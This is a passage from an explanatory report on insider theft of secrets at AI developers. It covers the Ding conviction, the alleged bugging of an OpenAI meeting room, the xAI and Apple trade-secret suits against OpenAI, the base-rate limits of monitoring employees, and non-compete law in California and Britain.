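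Least privilege could have done little here, because Ding needed to understand the systems he was helping to build. Blocking all uploads from company laptops to personal storage would have stopped his method without requiring software to recognise confidential files. But he might then have photographed the screen, and the block would have left other outside services open. The US Department of Justice alleges that Samaneh Ghandali, another Google engineer, moved hundreds of files to channels on an outside messaging platform, and that copies later reached personal devices and computers that two other defendants used for work at other companies.

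### What the court upheld

After an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that no rational jury could have concluded beyond reasonable doubt that Ding had this intent or knowledge when he took the files between May 2022 and April 2023.

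The timing mattered because some of the evidence of government ties dated from after the copying. Ding applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023. NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets* describes a Zhisuan memo, dated 14 December 2023, that listed government agencies and universities among the company's intended customers. The memo does not establish what Ding intended when he copied a file in 2022.

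The seven theft convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing on 1 September, Chhabria called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions are partly right, since Ding copied files for almost a year but then advertised his plans from a stage.

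Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, this was above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the crime. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and serve two years of supervised release after prison. Reports differ on the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives $25,000.

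Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, which reported in October 2026 that the US State Department had sanctioned his business network. There is less evidence that anyone used the documents than that he took them. The Justice Department's releases say Ding promised investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but they don't describe any supercomputer that he or Rongshu built.

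### Do thieves steal just before they leave?

Companies often watch employees most closely in the weeks before they leave. Much of the support for this practice comes from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected cases of insider crime since 2001. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), Moore, Cappelli and colleagues analysed 48 cases and described two patterns. In one, an employee who feels entitled to the work takes it to a new job. In the other, an ambitious leader wants the whole of a product or system, plans the theft more carefully, and may recruit colleagues to get the parts he cannot access.

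The 2012 CERT report *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* noted that many of the thieves in its files had stolen within 30 days of leaving. It recommended closer monitoring during the last 30 days of employment. This is practical for most companies, since they know who has resigned and can check a short list of people thoroughly.

However, CERT could study only thefts that somebody had discovered, and an employer that examines leavers more closely than other staff will discover more thefts by leavers. A thief who copied files and stayed for another five years might never enter the data. The finding also measures the share of known thieves who were about to leave, not the share of leavers who steal, which may be tiny even if every thief leaves.

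Suppose that a developer has 4,000 employees, two of whom are stealing. It runs a detector that catches 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people. The detector should catch 1.8 thieves on average and flag about 40 of the 3,998 innocent employees. That makes about 42 alerts, of which only 4 percent are right. The figures are invented, but the difficulty is general. With p for the share of thieves among the people watched, s for the detector's hit rate and f for its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

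ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When very few employees are guilty, most alerts will be false, even if the detector flags only a small share of innocent employees. In this company, halving that share to 0.5 percent would still leave more than 90 percent of alerts false.

Now suppose that 400 of the employees are about to leave and that both thieves are among them. If the developer runs the detector only on these leavers, it gets about six alerts, of which 31 percent are correct. It catches as many thieves as before but puts only four innocent people under suspicion. This improvement depends entirely on the assumption that both thieves are among the leavers.

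| People watched | Thieves among them | Expected alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Thieves caught, of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 employees | 2 | about 42 | 4% | 1.8 |
| 400 leavers | 2 | about 6 | 31% | 1.8 |
| 400 leavers | 1 | about 5 | 18% | 0.9 |
| 400 leavers | 0 | about 4 | 0% | 0 |

If thieves were no more likely to leave than other staff, on average a tenth of them would be among the 400 leavers. The share of correct alerts would then fall back to 4 percent, and the developer would miss nine thieves in ten even if the detector caught every thief among the leavers.

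Ding uploaded most of the files long before he left Google. His last upload in the main series came almost eight months before he resigned, when Google had no reason to expect him to leave. He made another upload in December, also before resigning, so monitoring that began at his resignation would have started too late for both. A review of the previous 30 days would have caught the December upload, but only a search going back 19 months would have reached the first one in the main series.

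Searching a longer period produces more false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent employees each month, and the months are independent, it will flag about 11 percent of them at least once in a year's logs. Among 398 innocent leavers, that means about 45 false alerts. If the detector still catches 1.8 thieves, about 4 percent of its alerts are right, as in the first example. Checking a full year of logs for all 4,000 employees would produce more than 450 false alerts, so leavers remain the better place to look. An investigator can then rank the alerts by what people did, giving an upload to a personal account more attention than a late login.

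### The recorder at OpenAI

As far as the public record shows, Alfozan had not announced that he was leaving OpenAI. The allegations against him involve a microphone as well as files. He joined the company's product team in July 2025 and had previously worked at Meta, according to his LinkedIn profile, cited in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026).

On 30 September 2026, a specialist team searching an executive conference room in San Francisco found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. Investigators believe that Alfozan put it there on about 28 September. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* describes a thumb-sized device with a microphone and a connection for a camera. Its stored data was encrypted. Hidden microphones inside a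 building are one of the attack vectors that RAND added in 2026.

The criminal complaint, as National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* summarises it, relies on several kinds of evidence:

- Security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room several times, although he had no authorisation to enter it or attend meetings there.
- He allegedly used an internal productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners.
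- A chatbot account in his wife's name, which investigators link to him through shared identifiers, contained questions about building and hiding recording equipment.
- On 5 October, a camera filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television.
- Later that day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* adds that the bag also held his wallet and identity card, and that OpenAI had installed the camera in the room after finding the first recorder. The company thus delayed confronting him to get better evidence. It restricted his access in stages and dismissed him on 9 October, the day the FBI arrested him.

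OpenAI announced the arrest on 13 October. In the statement, which Daily Pakistan (2026) reproduces, the company said it had used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from. It also said it had "no indications" at that time that the employee had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This is reassuring about large files, but it does not cover conversations. The room was used to discuss research, product plans, commercial deals and relations with governments, so a working microphone there could capture algorithmic insights and plans.

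Alfozan's lawyer at the time, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). He said that the arrest had come as a surprise and that Alfozan had been proud to work at OpenAI. He also pointed out that prosecutors had charged Alfozan only under a recording law and had not alleged that he stole trade secrets or worked for a foreign government.

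### From the October hearing to the release order

The October reports contained no allegation that a particular sponsor had sent Alfozan. In a filing before the detention hearing on 19 October, prosecutors said he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody because of the risk that he would flee.

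Much of that hearing concerned travel. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a court filing about Alfozan's flight, which prosecutors said was to Riyadh on 12 October. The defence answered that the ticket was prepaid and that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. His wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets paid for by a Saudi military official, according to prosecutors. The defence said the official was her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relayed the *Wall Street Journal*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to guarantee his bail and promised not to issue him travel documents, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Tse did not consider the guarantee sufficient.

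On 27 October, a grand jury indicted Alfozan on one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* reports that the indictment covers the period from about 28 September to 5 October. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

In late November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including recordings of dozens of meetings and conversations at OpenAI from September, and that he had uploaded some of the files to Dropbox, an online storage service. He had also allegedly used AI to make transcripts and renamed files according to their contents. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* quotes prosecutors describing the subject matter as "what may be trade secrets". They also found photographs on his phone of a confidential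 document about a business partnership.

If this evidence holds up, OpenAI's two-day detection time applies only to the device behind the television. Recordings from earlier in September would mean that sensitive conversations had been recorded for weeks without anyone noticing. Any copies on Dropbox would also be outside the company's control, but this would not show that another company or government received them.

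The ties to Saudi Arabia that prosecutors attribute to Alfozan may also have an innocent explanation. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that he was in contact with Saudi officials, including the communications minister, in August and September. He had also repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI assistant, about the company's meetings with that ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. But he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and had a public role in Saudi technology circles, and the minister had attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco. His lawyers portray him as a tinkerer who was too curious but had no worse motive.

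He allegedly also asked Codex for background on a confidential meeting, including company Slack messages. It is not public how much Codex told him or whether it had access to more than he did. A security team could use a log of such requests to spot a threat before anyone planted a microphone.

Prosecutors told the court the week before the 24 November bail hearing that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. At the hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker reported 540 recordings on one device, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings, and said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Having such material is not in itself theft, and he still faced only the single count of interception. Tse saw "no spy story" in the case as it stood, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer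 suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest. The conditions include an ankle monitor, a curfew and a ban on leaving the Northern District of California. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* gives 20 January 2027 as the planned start of the trial, though the defence intends to ask for a delay.

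### Warnings to staff and suspicion by nationality

OpenAI had warned its employees about spies before the arrest. In one training scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually asks about work. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, the company tells staff to use laptop privacy screens on public transport, to wipe whiteboards in case somebody has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff, and not to wear its logo outside the office. Some sessions cover "honey pots", agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

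These precautions are cheap and suited to protecting insights that someone could share in a conversation, but they cannot stop an employee who has decided to steal. Estimates of how common such employees are rely largely on guesswork. One security consultant told the *Journal* that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there", but he offered no data, and his company sells threat assessments.

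Several members of the Trump administration consider it a security weakness that AI companies employ Chinese nationals, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. The argument has some merit, because a government can pressure people through relatives at home or reward them for returning. Ding's plans for a Chinese start-up gave him a reason to take Google's files.

Nationality is a poor way to choose whom to investigate, though. Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 employees in the earlier example are foreign nationals and, most favourably for this policy, that both thieves are among them. Watching only that group would produce about 12 alerts, of which 15 percent would be right, half the figure for leavers under the equally favourable assumption. If one thief is an American citizen, the share drops to 8 percent and the developer cannot catch the American. Ahmad Abouammo,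 for example, whom a US court sentenced to 42 months for passing Twitter users' information to Saudi Arabia, was an American citizen.

The harm would fall mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. The United States tried a programme of this kind, the China Initiative, which led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Rights groups criticised the prosecutions, and the Biden administration ended the programme in 2022, The Wire China recounts. Even in Ding's case, where the theft was proven, the judge found too little evidence to link the theft to the Chinese state as well as to a Chinese business.

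A developer would also lose staff under such a policy. Many of the world's leading AI researchers come from China, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals. Researchers who expect suspicion at work have a reason to take their knowledge to a competitor, and those who stay may hesitate to report an approach from a foreign official if the report could make them suspects.

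Checks on employees' conduct avoid much of this harm. A developer can block uploads to personal accounts, investigate anyone who repeatedly seeks out meetings they aren't authorized to attend, and require every employee to disclose outside jobs and shareholdings. Google could have acted on Ding's undisclosed post at Rongshu without considering his nationality. These checks also produce false alarms, but an innocent employee can answer questions about an upload or a second job.

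## Engineers who left xAI for OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and nearly all went to OpenAI. xAI accused two of them of copying its source code as they left. On 24 September it also sued OpenAI, which it said had recruited them to get its secrets. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend it. xAI had to show what OpenAI itself had done, which is much harder than showing what one engineer had done, as prosecutors did to convict Ding.

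### What the law requires

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The owner has to show that the information is valuable because it is secret, that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), Lin quoted three definitions of misappropriation:

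- acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means;
- disclosing it without the owner's consent;
- using it without the owner's consent.

Improper means include theft, bribery and persuading someone to break a duty of confidentiality. They do not include independent discovery.

A company can be liable for its own acts, such as encouraging someone to steal, or for the acts of its employees. It is liable for an employee's acts only if the employee used the secret as part of the job and at least partly for the employer's benefit. If a recruit copies files before starting work but never uses them in the new job, the owner may have a claim against the recruit but not against the new employer.

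xAI had put some protection in place. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary on the case, xAI said that only a small group could open the code of its Grok models. It also said that it limited transfers out of its systems, monitored unusual downloads and made leavers certify that they had returned or deleted everything. These measures resemble those that RAND recommends at its second and third levels, yet by xAI's account two engineers still got source code onto their own devices.

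### Eight departures

xAI claimed that OpenAI had singled out two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, because of the code they could reach, and had enticed them with large pay packages to steal it, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported. Four days before the hearing in February, Lin published her tentative views on all eight leavers.

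| Leaver | What xAI alleged | Why it did not implicate OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Li, engineer | Downloaded source code while OpenAI was recruiting him, and disclosed secrets in an interview | He never worked at OpenAI, and no alleged fact showed that OpenAI asked for the code or recognised the secrets |
| Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code to his own device the day after accepting OpenAI's offer, and took a video of Musk discussing company plans | No alleged fact showed that he used either after he started |
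| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked him to sign a leaver's certificate | People can be hostile to a former employer for many reasons |
| Two employees | Shared xAI information with an unnamed third party | The information may not have been a trade secret, and sharing it was not shown to be part of their work for OpenAI |
| One employee | Tried to open xAI information after leaving | He did not succeed |
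| Two employees | Nothing specific | There was no act to assess |

Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) adds that the information in the fourth row came from work chats that the two had kept on personal devices. The employee in the fifth row had already started at OpenAI when he sought an internal document about making data centres more efficient.

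xAI's strongest argument was about timing. Li and Fraiture both copied code while they were exploring a move, and both were in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. At around the time of one of Li's downloads, the recruiter sent him a friendly "nw!" in reply to a message whose content xAI did not know. In the February order, Lin found this insufficient. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, in a passage that the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) quotes. People who take an employer's files often do so once they have decided to leave, which is also when they are talking to recruiters. The two would coincide whether or not a recruiter asked for anything.

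Fraiture's case came closest, because he started at OpenAI about a month after the alleged copying, in a similar role. OpenAI says he deleted the material before he joined. Lin did not have to decide whether that was true. She reasoned that if she inferred use from the copying and the new job alone, every employer would risk a lawsuit whenever it hired somebody who had secretly taken files. She called this "a hair's breadth away" from punishing mere possession.

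At the hearing, xAI's lawyers argued that evidence of encouragement would come from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents. But a plaintiff reaches discovery only with a plausible complaint. In March, xAI asked for a six-month pause to gather more material, and Lin refused. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), she held that xAI should have investigated before it sued. This ordinary rule protects companies from rivals who sue first and look for a reason afterwards, but it also makes it harder to sue a company that keeps the evidence of its wrongdoing to itself.

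### Keeping Li out of OpenAI

xAI had more success against Li himself. OpenAI offered him a job on 28 July 2025 and he had accepted by 1 August. On 28 August, xAI filed its *Complaint* (2025) against him, so it had noticed the alleged copying within weeks. Google took 19 months to find most of what Ding had taken. The FBI acted even sooner than xAI's lawyers. According to Li's filings, as Beck Reed Riden summarise them, agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued and seized three phones and several computers. They told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation.

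Lin also presided over this case. On 2 September she signed the court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which required Li to do the following:

- hand over his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's confidential information;
- list every place where he had kept any of it;
- stay out of any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion;
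- avoid discussing generative AI with those companies' staff, suppliers or customers until then.

Li could object to the first two demands under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. The order was due to expire on 7 October unless the court extended it.

OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer. This was a clear security gain for xAI, since Li could not use its code at OpenAI, but it also damaged xAI's suit against OpenAI. The trade secret lawyer Tishler (2026) observed in *XAI V. OpenAI* that by keeping Li out of OpenAI, xAI lost the chance to argue that OpenAI had used what he allegedly stole.

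### An interview about Grok 4

By then, Li had already given OpenAI a presentation in a job interview. xAI's amended complaint, filed in March 2026, centres on this interview. Li had been a senior engineer responsible for Grok 4's reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and for other work after the main training run. xAI said that OpenAI was behind in these areas and that Li met the leaders of OpenAI's teams working on them. It also said that OpenAI typically asks candidates to present a past project.

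xAI also described a set of slides, but did not file a copy or claim that Li had shown them on a screen. The slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes, the sources of problems in later training and the methods that had worked best. If the description is right, an engineer who heard the presentation could avoid repeating experiments that xAI had already paid for.

Lin dismissed the amended complaint on 15 June 2026, in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She wrote that asking candidates about earlier work is routine in hiring, and that xAI had no facts suggesting that OpenAI asked for anything secret. A candidate can give a good presentation about reinforcement learning without revealing an employer's methods, because much of the field is public.

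xAI relied heavily on the first slide, which carried the words "confidential material". For this label to show that OpenAI knew it was receiving trade secrets, three things had to be true. Li must have displayed the page or read the label aloud, the interviewers must have understood that the material was confidential to xAI, and they must have realised that it was a trade secret and not merely sensitive. Lin found an innocent explanation at each step. Li might have used the slides as private notes, for instance, or the label might have referred to his own agreement with OpenAI to keep his application quiet.

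She contrasted this with a case in which the biotechnology company Genentech sued a competitor. The competitor had allegedly received a report with Genentech's name and the word "confidential" on its cover, along with a warning not to show it to others. Based on this comparison, a developer could take the easy precaution of putting its name on every page of its internal documents, but this would not help when an engineer shares information in conversation.

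Lin's second reason was that, even if OpenAI's interviewers had recognised the secrets, xAI alleged only that they had listened. She read "acquisition" as requiring some active effort, so passively receiving a secret would not count. On that reading, an interviewer who asks for the exact recipe is in a different position from one who asks about a recent project and is told the recipe anyway.

### What the rulings leave undecided

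When a judge rules on a motion to dismiss, she assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Lin did not examine OpenAI's code or hear from its interviewers, and she did not rule out a leak. She wrote in February that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees". In June she considered Li's refusal, in his own case, to say whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI. She concluded that even if a court could infer from his silence that he had, it would not follow that OpenAI knew.

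xAI would later have faced the harder question of how to prove that its training code had been used. The owner of a customer list can point to a competitor who starts calling the customers. Training code leaves fewer visible traces in a finished model, and the people who build these models do not fully understand how they work. Tishler, who also wrote the Beck Reed Riden commentary, looked for older cases that offer a way around this problem. Autodesk, which makes design software, survived a motion to dismiss because a competitor's program had the same peculiar bugs as its own. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a former employee of taking its code. It obtained an injunction after a new competitor demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after the employee's last day at WeRide. WeRide's expert thought nobody could have developed it independently in that time.

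Both kinds of evidence are hard to find in AI. A bug in training code may never show up in a model's answers, and developers release better models so often that a sudden improvement proves little. xAI would probably have needed OpenAI's internal experiment records. If those showed a team changing its training recipe the week after Li's interview, xAI's case would be much stronger. So far, no outsider is known to have seen them.

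xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July. OpenAI is asking for about $1 million in legal fees and says xAI brought the case in bad faith, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Lin's reading of "acquisition" looks like the more open of her two reasons. The Act speaks of a person who acquires a secret while knowing of its improper origin, and does not say that the person must have gone looking for it. But winning on that point alone would not be enough to revive the claim about the interview, since xAI would still have to show that the interviewers knew what they were hearing.

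### Apple's suit, and files going the other way

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 in a dispute over consumer devices, not AI models. Apple alleges several of the elements that Lin had found missing. PPC Land (2026) reports that Apple also sued OpenAI's hardware subsidiary, io Products, and two former Apple employees. Tang Tan worked at Apple for 24 years and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple in January 2026.

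Apple alleges a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level", as quoted in JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Gurman's *Apple Suing OpenAI, Two Former Employees for Trade Secrets Theft* (2026) reports Apple's claim that OpenAI encouraged Apple staff to share components and drawings of unreleased products. Apple also says that people who had already moved to OpenAI told candidates what to bring and how to avoid Apple's security checks, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). If an OpenAI executive did ask candidates for secrets, that would be conduct by OpenAI itself, which xAI could not show.

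Liu allegedly kept a company laptop and used it to download protected material. Apple says a "rare" bug left him with access to its servers for weeks after his employment ended, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026). Promptly revoking a leaver's access and collecting the laptop are among the simplest measures in RAND's guidance, and Apple can easily afford them. OpenAI blames the leftover access on how Apple managed its accounts. It also says that current Apple employees had asked Liu to help them find material for their own work, and that Tan had told his team not to use other companies' confidential information, according to Freedom Bunker's *Judge "Highly Likely" To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back* (2026).

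The two sides also disagree about whether Liu used Apple's trade secrets. Apple's forensic expert concluded that he used a file containing trade secrets in March 2026, two months after he left, and OpenAI's expert disputes the evidence for this. According to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Fights To Toss Apple's 'Rotten' Trade Secret Theft Suit*, OpenAI asked the court in August to dismiss the suit as speculative.

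On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila gave Apple early access to part of the evidence, partly because somebody might destroy it, according to TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026). OpenAI must produce its interview guides and scripts for candidates from Apple, technical presentations that mention Apple technology, and forensic images it had already collected. Apple may also question Liu, Tan and a third former employee under oath. Davila refused early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. Apple can now examine how OpenAI interviews a competitor's engineers, which xAI never got to do in its suit against OpenAI.

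At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues and agreed to copy the contents of devices belonging to 14 employees, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports. Davila can enforce the promise, but it is not an admission, and he has not ruled that OpenAI stole anything.

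Hours before that hearing, OpenAI in turn accused a former employee of sending more than 100 highly confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. The employee had come from Apple and returned there after six months. Some transfers allegedly took place just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, the employee's last day. The files included hardware images, manufacturing data and supplier details. OpenAI says the employee later presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it has policies against using former employers' information and found no evidence to support the claim.

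OpenAI made the accusation more than four months after the alleged transfers, though the date it first noticed them has not been reported. It asked for time to find out whether Apple has the files or used them before bringing counterclaims. This is prudent, because the personal accounts alone would not make Apple liable under the reasoning OpenAI used against xAI. The alleged presentation would matter more, because executives who hear a competitor's unreleased product plans from someone who has just left that company would be unlikely to mistake them for general experience.

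### How often people move

Lawsuits reveal only the job moves that someone contests. About 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. In *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that hiring on that scale is not in itself illegal in California, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if employees had taken documents and the company was using them.

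SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, published a broader comparison of staff retention in its *State of Talent Report* (2025). Of the people hired at least two years earlier, 80 percent at Anthropic were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. The corresponding ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1.

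SignalFire's figures come from online career data, which can be late or incomplete and won't show a job that someone keeps secret for three months. A ratio of eight to one could mean 80 people against ten or eight against one. The figures also predate the departures from xAI and Meta's large hiring drive in the summer of 2025, so they are weak evidence about the present. Still, even at Anthropic's rate, a developer that hires 1,000 people loses 200 of them within two years. Not all of them go to a competitor or know anything sensitive, but some knowledge leaves with them even if nobody steals a file.

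### Why California lets them go

In many places, an employer could slow this movement with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such promises since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, with a few exceptions, such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, the ban has also applied to agreements signed in other states.

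Courts in California also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets employers elsewhere argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the person cannot avoid using their secrets. Tishler explains that in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court reasoned that accepting the doctrine would in effect impose non-competes. Similarly, the federal trade secret act lets a judge attach conditions to someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". The order against Li met this test because xAI could point to files as evidence.

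The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's ban on non-competes had helped make Silicon Valley rich. He compared the Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Both had strong universities and had grown on military contracts, but Silicon Valley had pulled ahead by the 1990s. AnnaLee Saxenian had explained this in 1994 by a culture in which engineers changed jobs freely and talked to one another. Gilson thought that culture grew out of the law. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so an engineer there who wanted to join a competitor might have to sit out a year or two in a fast-moving field, while an engineer in California could start right away.

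According to Gilson, much of the valuable knowledge in such an industry is tacit, meaning that people gain it through experience and cannot easily write it down. When they change employers, the knowledge spreads, and companies combine it with what they already know. Companies in the region can then find new products when their old ones decline. No company would choose this arrangement on its own, because each would like to learn from its competitors' former staff while keeping its own staff from leaving. The ban solves this by taking the choice away from all of them.

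Gilson acknowledged that companies have less reason to pay for discoveries they expect departing staff to take with them. This is a serious drawback, and he therefore did not claim that every state should copy California. Whether the spread of ideas is worth the weaker incentive depends on the industry, and his history of two regions cannot separate the effect of the law from the regions' other differences.

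*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested one step in the argument, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. From 1994 to 2001, an average of 1.95 percent of college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers each month. Living in Silicon Valley raised the rate by about 0.8 percentage points, or about 40 percent of the average. If about 2.7 percent of a group leaves each month, only about half remains after two years. The developers in SignalFire's data kept their recruits longer than that, although the two sources count different people and different kinds of departure.

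Two further comparisons help show the law's role. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that something about the state mattered, not only the local culture. But outside the computer industry, Californians moved no more often than people in other states, although the ban covered them too. The law seems to have allowed job-hopping but not to have been enough to cause it. The researchers expected this, because in their model job-hopping is worthwhile in industries where many firms try different designs for the same component and workers can then move to the firm with the best one.

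The study covers only men with degrees and falls mostly within the dot-com boom, when good engineers had unusually many offers. It also tracks job moves rather than ideas. Almeida and Kogut had come closer to tracking ideas in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), which used citations between semiconductor patents as a rough record of who learned from whom. They found that knowledge stayed local in only some regions, above all Silicon Valley, and that the movement of engineers between companies influenced how it spread. Patents leave out the unpublished techniques that matter most to AI developers, but the result supports Gilson's view that know-how moves with people.

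A developer trying to protect its training methods would see the spread of knowledge that Gilson describes as a leak, not a benefit. If developers are right that some of their methods are dangerous when used carelessly, the leak can also harm people outside the industry, and Gilson's argument about regional growth does not cover that harm.

### Paid to stay away in Britain

British employers have more power over departing staff. Courts there will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Employers can also put departing staff on garden leave, which means they stay at home on full pay during their notice period. They are still employed, so they cannot start work for a competitor, but they no longer see new information.

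Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its AI staff in Britain to paid non-competes of six months or a year. Google said it used such terms selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly urged staff not to sign non-competes and said people contacted him in despair every week.

The delay makes what people remember less valuable. At the rate of algorithmic progress that RAND's 2026 report cites, the best methods would improve by a factor of about 1.7 in six months and 2.8 in a year. A researcher who spent a year at home would return with year-old methods, many of which competitors may have found for themselves. Some knowledge, such as which expensive ideas failed, stays valuable for longer.

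This protection keeps the researcher out of a fast-moving field for a year. The developer pays a salary for no work and may find it harder to recruit people who can choose California instead. A competitor with staff in both London and San Francisco can also hire in San Francisco without waiting, so a long leave in London protects only what the London staff know.

### Files and memory

When Li or Fraiture copied source code, the transfer left traces that xAI could find and a judge could act on. Examiners can search a laptop for copied files, compare them with the originals and delete the copies. A developer can also block such uploads. These controls often fail, as Apple's leftover server access shows, but everyone involved knows how they should work.

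California courts treat a memorised trade secret in much the same way as a written one. But employees are entitled to take their general skill and experience with them, and in research it is hard to separate these from trade secrets. Suppose an engineer learned at xAI that a certain reward scheme makes models worse, and at OpenAI she advises a colleague against trying it. She might be disclosing xAI's test results or using ordinary professional judgement, and she may not know herself where the opinion came from.

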